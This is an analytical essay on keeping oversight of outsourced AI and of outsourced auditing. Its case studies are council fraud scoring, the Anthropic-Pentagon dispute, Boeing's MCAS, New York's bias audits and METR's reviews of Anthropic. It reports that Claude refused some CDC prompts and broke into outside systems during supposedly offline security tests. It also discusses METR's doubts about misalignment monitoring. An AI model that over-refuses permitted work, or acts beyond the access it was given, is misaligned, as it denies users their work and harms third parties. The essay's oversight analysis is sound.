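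Removing the reviewers would be a mistake. It would reduce errors from 59 to 50, but the system's 5% error rate would still be over the limit. If the system alone had been within the limit, the council could have kept it and let officers override it only when they had new evidence.

Some results should halt the system without waiting for the quarterly figures. If two wrongful refusals in a sample have the same cause, such as a blank address field, there are probably more, and the council should suspend proposals for all claims with that feature while it looks for them. A quarter without usable figures should count as a failed one. Otherwise a department or supplier that expects bad figures could keep the system running by not producing any.

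## Keeping control of an outside system once it is installed

If the supplier replaces the system in April, the council has to measure the error rate again, because the rate it measured in March describes the old system. If the supplier withdraws the system, the council needs another way to decide claims. More organisations now depend on suppliers in this way, often for their most important systems.

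### What British financial firms know about the AI they buy

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) covers the fourth survey of financial firms on AI by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) gives the main figures. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated high-materiality, roughly those whose failure would matter most, up from 35% in 2024. Of the respondents, 77% claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had built themselves and 24% claimed deep knowledge of those they had bought, while 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and their contracts with them.

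The 53% is a share of systems, and ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported, so a few heavy users could change it substantially. The figures on knowledge are shares of respondents, who rated themselves. A firm may also call its knowledge "deep" because it employs the people who built the system. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't mean the firm can explain an output.

The number of high-materiality systems rose, even though their share of the total fell from 16% to about 7%, so the number of high-materiality systems that came from outside must have risen by more than half. Some of that increase could reflect a different set of firms answering. About half of the respondents had difficulty overseeing systems that third parties supply or strongly influence. Of the respondents, 40% see critical dependence on third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% see it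 as one for the next one to three years.

The Treasury has designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties", and regulators were due to start supervising them directly in July 2026. This oversight covers only resilience, meaning whether the services keep running. It does not cover whether a lending model hosted on them turns down the wrong people. Wraight notes that the bank using the model remains responsible for its own checks and contingency plans.

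### Noticing that the system has changed

The simplest control over a hosted system is to request a fixed version. Every request names a dated release, and the supplier either answers with that release or returns an error. If the council's software requests "the latest version" instead, the supplier can change how claims are scored without the council doing anything. Suppliers eventually retire old releases, but a fixed version lets the council choose when to switch to a newer one within the notice period in its contract.

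The council can use that period to rerun a fixed set of test claims. Suppose it keeps 400 past claims whose correct outcomes investigators have established, and the old version gets 380 of them right. The new version answers 20 claims differently, correcting four of the old version's errors but introducing 16 new ones. It therefore gets 368 right, and accuracy has fallen from 95% to 92%.

By the test the council used for paired addresses, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 only about once in 85 times. If the council had tested each version on a different sample of 400 claims and found 95% and 92%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 12 times. Using the same claims for both versions makes a difference easier to detect because the comparison leaves out the 380 answers that did not change.

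If the 400 claims are a fair sample, a fall of three percentage points would mean 3,000 more wrong proposals a year. The council should read the 16 new errors before deciding what to do. If 12 of them involve tenants who are paid weekly, the supplier may have a specific fault to fix. The council should also check which results changed when the total stays the same, since an update that corrects ten claims and gets ten others wrong leaves accuracy at 95% but moves the errors to different people.

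A language model may answer some test claims differently on a second run even if it has not been updated, so the council should run the old version twice to see how many answers change. The supplier of a hosted system receives the test claims whenever the council runs them, and could adjust the system to do well on them. The council can limit this risk by reserving some of the claims for use only after major updates. It should also add recent claims every few months and keep the old ones, because tenants' circumstances and the benefit rules change.

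Suppliers sometimes make changes without announcing them. To catch these, the council could run 60 of the test claims every week. If an update would alter 5% of answers, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 would change. If a scoring service normally gives identical files identical scores, a single changed score is enough reason to call the supplier. The council should also record its own changes, such as a reworded form or a new threshold, or it may blame the supplier for differences it caused itself.

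Once the new version has passed its tests, the council can run it beside the old one for a week or two without using its answers, then let it handle a tenth of the claims while keeping the old version ready to take over. During the side-by-side run, the council pays for two answers to each claim. For steps the council has already decided to leave to software alone, rerunning the test set may be enough.

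Logs matter most when the other safeguards fail. Suppose the faulty update runs for six weeks before anyone notices, and the council receives about 11,500 claims in that time. The council can use its logs to rerun those claims on the old version and find the ones where the two versions disagree. At the rate in the test, there would be about 580, and the update would have got about 460 of them wrong. Officers can review 580 files in a few weeks. Without the logs, the council would have to wait for tenants to complain or reopen every claim. This only works if the council holds the logs itself and can still run the old version.

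### Fallbacks and a rehearsed exit

A supplier may lose the right to provide a system. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Customers had done nothing wrong, and no contract could have obliged Anthropic to defy the order.

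If the council had relied on one of those models, it would have lost access for 13 working days, while about 5,200 claims arrived. If it had also cut its team to four officers, each with six hours a day for claims, they could have handled about 1,700 at eleven minutes each. About 3,500 tenants would have been left waiting, and the officers would have had no time to investigate fraud.

The council could instead pay every claim that arrives during an outage and check a random sample later. About 52 of the 5,200 claims would be fraudulent, and the service would normally have flagged 47 of them. At £2,000 a claim, paying those 47 would cost £94,000, some of it recoverable. Elected councillors might well accept that loss to avoid delaying thousands of honest tenants, but they should decide before an outage and not leave the choice to whoever is on duty.

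The council could also fall back on an older version of the same model or on a second supplier. An older version would have helped in June because the order covered only two models. A second supplier gives less protection than it seems to if both firms build on the same underlying model, so the council has to ask whether they do. It also has to test the replacement and set a new threshold for it, since a score of 80 may mean something different on another system. A downloaded model avoids this kind of interruption because no supplier can switch off the council's copy, though a government could still forbid its use.

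The council will have little evidence that its exit plan works until it tries it. It could switch the service off for one day each quarter and check whether the fallback starts, how many claims officers complete and whether anyone still knows how to assess a file unaided. Once a year it could also ask the supplier for a full export of its records and try to load them into another system. These rehearsals will be inconvenient and cause some delay, but it is better to discover in a planned test than during an outage that the export omits the reasons for past decisions.

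### The dispute over Claude's use limits

Customers and suppliers can also disagree over use limits, which are rules set by contract, technical restriction or law on what a system may be used for. In 2026 a dispute over two such limits led to a public break between Anthropic and the American military.

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, including in Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders identify targets. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military's version of Anthropic's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control.

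These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, and it could not see the military's prompts. The military's version of Claude included a monitor that gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had accepted the limits for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

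In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, argued about this by email for months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic*). In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered every contract for AI services to include the "any lawful use" wording.

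Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The district court pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

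Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even unrelated business. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael wrote "we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

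### Who should control military decisions

The Pentagon's main argument is that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces under the law, but do not elect Anthropic. If a company can sell the military a system and then decide which lawful operations the system may support, the company has taken over part of a public decision. Hegseth called this seizing "veto power". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who distrusts the AI companies far more than Hegseth does, raises a related concern in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). She worries that private corporations are making decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility.

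The department also argued that it could not rely on Anthropic during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions to its limits, but that officials would have had to call the company in real time to get one. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable its software at a critical moment.

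Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and before the designation he told the department that it had no objection to the one its executive had asked about. He defended the ban on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

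The Pentagon's fear of refusals has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, but a refusal that is annoying in a public health office could lead to deaths in combat. A commander should know before an operation what the system will and will not do. Having to call the vendor during the operation is a poor arrangement for both the military and the vendor.

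The argument about a veto is weaker. If a company declines to sell a product for some purpose, its customer can still buy another, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. The argument would be stronger if only one company could supply what the military needed, or if Anthropic had kept a hidden means of interfering. Amodei's point about reliability is also more than a moral preference, because a maker's warning that its system is unfit for a task is evidence, and a sensible deployer would test for the fault. The department could still reasonably want to run those tests and draw its own conclusion.

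### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on the military's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
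| Must the supplier mean harm? | In effect yes, since the law is aimed at covert attacks | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it publicly | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless, since Anthropic later responded and failed |
| Result | Court strikes down this designation and the wider boycott | The other designation stands |

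*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that Judge Rita Lin's order in the San Francisco case leaves the Pentagon free to switch to another supplier, a choice Anthropic had never contested. Lin objected to the measures that went beyond that choice. The government had already backed away from some of them. Its lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

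The appeals court's two-judge majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as requiring deception and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

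The most interesting disagreement for anyone running an outside system is about updates. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed copy of Claude, and can only offer a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber".

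Both are right up to a point. Fixing a version protects a deployer from its supplier only until the deployer needs the next version, and a military competing with other militaries will need it soon. The department could test each release on a fixed set of military tasks and count new refusals, as the council would count new errors. Such a test might miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, but that risk would remain with any supplier. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The difference was that the department no longer trusted Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges at the Washington hearing suggested that an unpredictable tool and a distrusted vendor could together be reason enough.

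In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has previously reversed similar rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

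### How long it took to stop

Some civilian agencies blocked Claude within hours of the president's announcement. The military gave itself up to 180 days to stop using it, a period that would have ended in early September, between the two rulings. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran after the ban, including to identify targets. Because of the transition period, this was not necessarily a breach, but the military was fighting a war with a system its own leadership had declared a security risk.

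Anthropic's lawyers pointed to the same contradiction. The department required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April. Lin had suspended one designation on 26 March, but the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other.

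An organisation that needs six months to stop using a system has little leverage over its supplier during that time. The supplier also has little leverage if it has agreed not to abandon the organisation. A rehearsed plan for leaving would have served the Pentagon better than the threat of a blacklist. It would also have made the two limits less alarming, because a customer who can leave in a week doesn't need to worry much about what a supplier might demand later.

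### Four ways to enforce a use limit

Anthropic's rivals accepted terms it had refused. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, that agreed to put AI on the military's classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its agreement nevertheless contains limits much like Anthropic's, ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

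OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon permits "all lawful purposes" but also contains prohibitions, Fortune (2026) reports, so much depends on which wording prevails in a dispute. The Intercept argues that the deal allows any use the government considers legal. Anthropic had a similar worry about a late offer that included some of its own wording. The company thought the Pentagon could set the restrictions aside when it judged this necessary, according to a person familiar with the talks quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

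Even a well-worded clause has little effect if the supplier can't see a breach. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had been used in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A supplier in that position can refuse to renew the contract, but it may never learn of the breach that would give it a reason to refuse.

*Technical restriction.* A model can refuse a request, or a separate filter can block it, without anyone at the supplier reading classified material. OpenAI says it will enforce its limits partly through technical systems it plans to build. But the software receives only the request, not the purpose behind it. A request to find patterns in the movements of 10,000 phones looks much the same whether the owners are foreign soldiers or American protesters, so a filter strict enough to stop the tracking of protesters will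 often obstruct the tracking of soldiers too.

A customer can also ask for looser restrictions. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contracts and received a document describing "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. According to The Intercept, which is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, the Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon now says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The public cannot check, because the text under the same heading in the contract update of 27 February is entirely redacted.

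*Supplier staff.* That update also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. They may see how people use the system, which Anthropic could not. But their job is to make it work, and they are bound by military secrecy. An engineer who noticed a prohibited use would need permission to report it and a manager willing to risk the contract. The update's "System Oversight" section might explain how this works, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, though it had not yet received their contracts for classified networks.

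A statute binds every supplier and every official, and a customer cannot negotiate it away. "All lawful uses" is a reasonable standard where the law is good, but American surveillance law has a well-known gap. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that agencies may lawfully buy people's data from brokers, and that using AI to analyse enough of it could amount to mass surveillance. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reports that, after criticism, the two parties added wording on commercially acquired information to a contract that had mentioned only "private information". The new wording narrows the gap only for OpenAI's models, and only while both sides keep it.

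| Method | Who might notice a breach | Who can stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer, or a supplier with access to records | The supplier, by suing or ending the service | The supplier often sees nothing |
| Technical restriction | The software | The software, one request at a time | Cannot reliably tell one purpose from another |
| Supplier staff | Engineers on site | Their managers, if they find out | Secrecy and loyalty to the sale |
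| Law | Inspectors, legislators and courts | Courts and legislators | Gaps, delay and little access to secret uses |

Law is the best place for limits that should bind a whole government, since it would be odd for Americans' protection from surveillance to depend on which company won a contract. A law still needs someone with access to the facts to check compliance, as the unresolved argument over Israel's Lavender system shows. For classified work, that could be an inspector general or a congressional committee with the right to read the logs. Until such a law exists, suppliers' limits are a weak substitute, but they force a customer that wants them removed to say so openly.

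An ordinary deployer can combine several of these methods at little expense. Suppose the council promises tenants that it will use the fraud score only for rent-support claims, and another department later asks for scores on people it would like to evict. The contract can forbid this, and the software can reject any request without a valid claim number. The council should also give someone outside the housing department a monthly count of requests. If the council received 100,000 claims in a year and the service processed 112,000 requests, some of the extra 12,000 will be tests and reruns, and someone should have to explain the rest.

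## Handing the checking itself to outsiders

Testing a fraud score, seeding errors and reading a supplier's logs require statisticians and software testers, and a housing department may employ neither. The department can pay an outside checker, who may already have tested similar products and can start at once. Councils that use the same service can also share a checker and split the cost. If a thorough test costs £200,000, twenty councils pay £10,000 each, but a mistake by the checker will then mislead all twenty.

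Governments hand checking to outsiders for much the same reasons. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a Senate committee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to certify aircraft without help from the manufacturers' own staff.

Outsourcing the checking is also a form of delegation, and a certificate marked "compliant" can leave a council knowing as little as its officer knew about the score of 87. The council therefore has to keep the power to choose and replace the checker, see the evidence behind a conclusion, and act on it even if the supplier objects.

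### The Gujarat experiment

In most audit markets the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the next contract by reporting bad news. The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The firm visits three times and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water. The plants hired the firms themselves, often for less than the measurements would have cost, so some firms were probably inventing their readings.

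*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, run with the state's regulator. The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to reformed audits for two years. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, typically ten days later. Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors.

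| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Did auditors expect rechecks? | No | Yes, of 20% of readings |
| Did pay depend on accuracy? | No | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
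| Dust readings that the rechecks put there | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed group. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved rather than merely attracting more honest ones.

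About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). A few extremely dirty plants contributed to this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

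Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. An accurate audit would probably have achieved little if the regulator had not acted on it.

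Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

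### How far this carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises in AI auditing, since a supplier that picks its own auditor can shop for a lenient one, just as a textile plant can. Most of the remedy also applies to a system like the council's fraud score. An auditor can reassess a random sample of claims and report an error rate, and someone else can check the auditor's work.

Suppose the auditor is meant to examine 300 claims, of which 6% are wrong, but declares them all correct without checking any. If a second body rechecks 60 of them at random, it has only about a 2% chance of finding no errors. Rechecking a fifth of the claims is therefore enough to expose an auditor who invents all the results, but probably not one who reports an error rate of 5% instead of 6%. Neither the supplier nor the department that bought the system should choose the auditor. A council's audit committee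 could choose the auditor instead, or a national body that serves many councils.

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and far fewer organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. An auditor also needs time to learn how a complicated client works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such clients. An AI developer could have the same auditor for several years, provided the developer cannot end the appointment early.

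Measurement is the harder problem for AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could check the first team's reading by putting a probe into the same chimney. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies, by contrast, do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about that risk, and a bonus for agreeing with the recheck would encourage them to think alike without making either more accurate.

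### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than letting a company choose its auditor. It allows approved manufacturers to run units whose members confirm, on the agency's behalf, that a design meets the rules. Boeing employed the members of its unit. The arrangement has a serious justification, because Boeing's engineers knew its aircraft better than anyone at the agency, and flying had become much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on people like them.

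The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing's unit as the project went on. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the agency at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

One new feature was MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing first let MCAS move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised this to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training requirements did not. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each plane repeatedly set off MCAS. Both planes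 crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA had the formal authority to examine any part of the design but lacked the information to know where to look. A 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. The FAA relied on Boeing employees to act on its behalf, and some of them knew about the test but did not tell the agency. The committee also cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

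Doing the checking inside the agency would not have solved everything, because experts' access to the evidence is of little use if their managers defer to the company. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cable.

Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people who join a manufacturer's unit, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. Before delegating certain decisions about critical features, the agency must itself check the assumptions about how pilots will react. A similar division makes sense for AI. A supplier can run routine tests of a minor update, while the deployer's own checker examines anything new and checks the assumption that a reviewer will notice when it fails.

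The reforms have not removed the conflict. An expert panel that the Act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members. In 2019 the FAA took back the final safety sign-off on each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of this work, with the company and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. An agency that keeps doing part of a job retains people who know how to do it, and can compare their results with the company's.

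### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The FAA knew which aircraft it had to certify, but this law leaves employers to work out whether they need an audit.

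The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 100 of 500 men and 60 of 500 women, the rates are 20% and 12%, and the "impact ratio" for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

*Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, 2021) distinguishes a technical audit, a narrow test of a system's inputs and outputs, from a regulatory audit, which inspects whether an organisation complies with its duties. New York requires the technical kind, and the auditor does not have to check whether the tool predicts good work or whether recruiters can sensibly overrule it. The auditor cannot be someone who helped build the tool or has a financial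 interest in the companies involved, but the employer or the supplier still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat.

The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human's conclusion. An employer that decides its recruiters use a score as one factor among several can therefore skip the audit and publish nothing. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, or may have had no tool that it covered. An outsider cannot tell which, and the paper calls this situation "null compliance".

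For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the new audits. They concluded that vague definitions had left companies and auditors to decide for themselves what the law required. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed from employers and suppliers.

A regulator with the power to demand records could have resolved much of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department mostly waited for complaints, and received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline by calling about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

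The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one not complying. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These were only potential, but a few borderline cases would not explain so large a gap. Candidates can't easily complain, since they may not know that software rejected them. Fines start at $500, so an employer that doesn't expect to be checked has little reason to pay for an audit that could embarrass it.

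### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside review has mostly been voluntary at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of the risks from its own models. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

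The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Among other dangers, it assesses whether misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page report, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards.

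In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low, mainly because of the limits of what those models could do and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

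METR could not establish that the models were aligned. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with the "low" rating would miss most of these reservations, and would not know that the agreement might lapse as the models improve.

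Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments led only to minor changes. The company deserves credit for allowing an unflattering review to be published, but readers can't know whether it would have allowed a harsher one.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

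METR used wider access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version expressed less certainty and described a factor above two as plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

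The public cannot check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could at least report that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That is much better than undisclosed redactions, but readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

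*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's people are too close to those they review. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties could disqualify an accountant.

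Gyges is right that METR has little authority. METR can publish a warning but cannot delay a model, and Anthropic decides whether METR keeps its access. The reviews still have some value, because METR has published findings that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid.

Preparing material for an outsider can expose a mistake. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests that were meant to have no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth in August, after it noticed some overlooked transcripts while gathering material for METR. An outside partner had built all the tests involved, so a company that hires outsiders to help with its checks also has to check their work.

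Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. A legal duty answers part of Gyges's objection, because a developer cannot cancel the audit after a bad result. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it could still pick a lenient one, and nobody would know without rechecking some of the work. The findings could also be out of date. METR published its conclusions about July's models in October and November, and an annual audit could describe much older systems.

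### When a private body does public work

An American agency that hands its checking to a private body also has to satisfy the Constitution. The Supreme Court set out the current test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poorer households, schools, libraries and health clinics. Telecommunications companies have to pay into the fund. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their rate every quarter, using cost estimates from a private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company.

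Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given too much power to the FCC and that the FCC had passed too much of it to the company. A federal appeals court found the combination unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3.

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated the company as an adviser. The FCC controls appointments to the company's board, the company must follow FCC rules and cannot make policy, and its estimates have no effect until the FCC approves them. The Court relied on a 1940 case in which it had allowed private boards of coal producers to propose prices because a public agency could approve, reject or change them. In 1936 it had struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set binding terms for others. A private body may therefore help an agency as long as the agency keeps final authority.

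Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He objected mainly to Congress's delegation to the FCC, before the company became involved. He argued that only Congress may tax, and that it had let the FCC raise money without setting a rate or a cap. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed with the majority, doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against delegating to private bodies.

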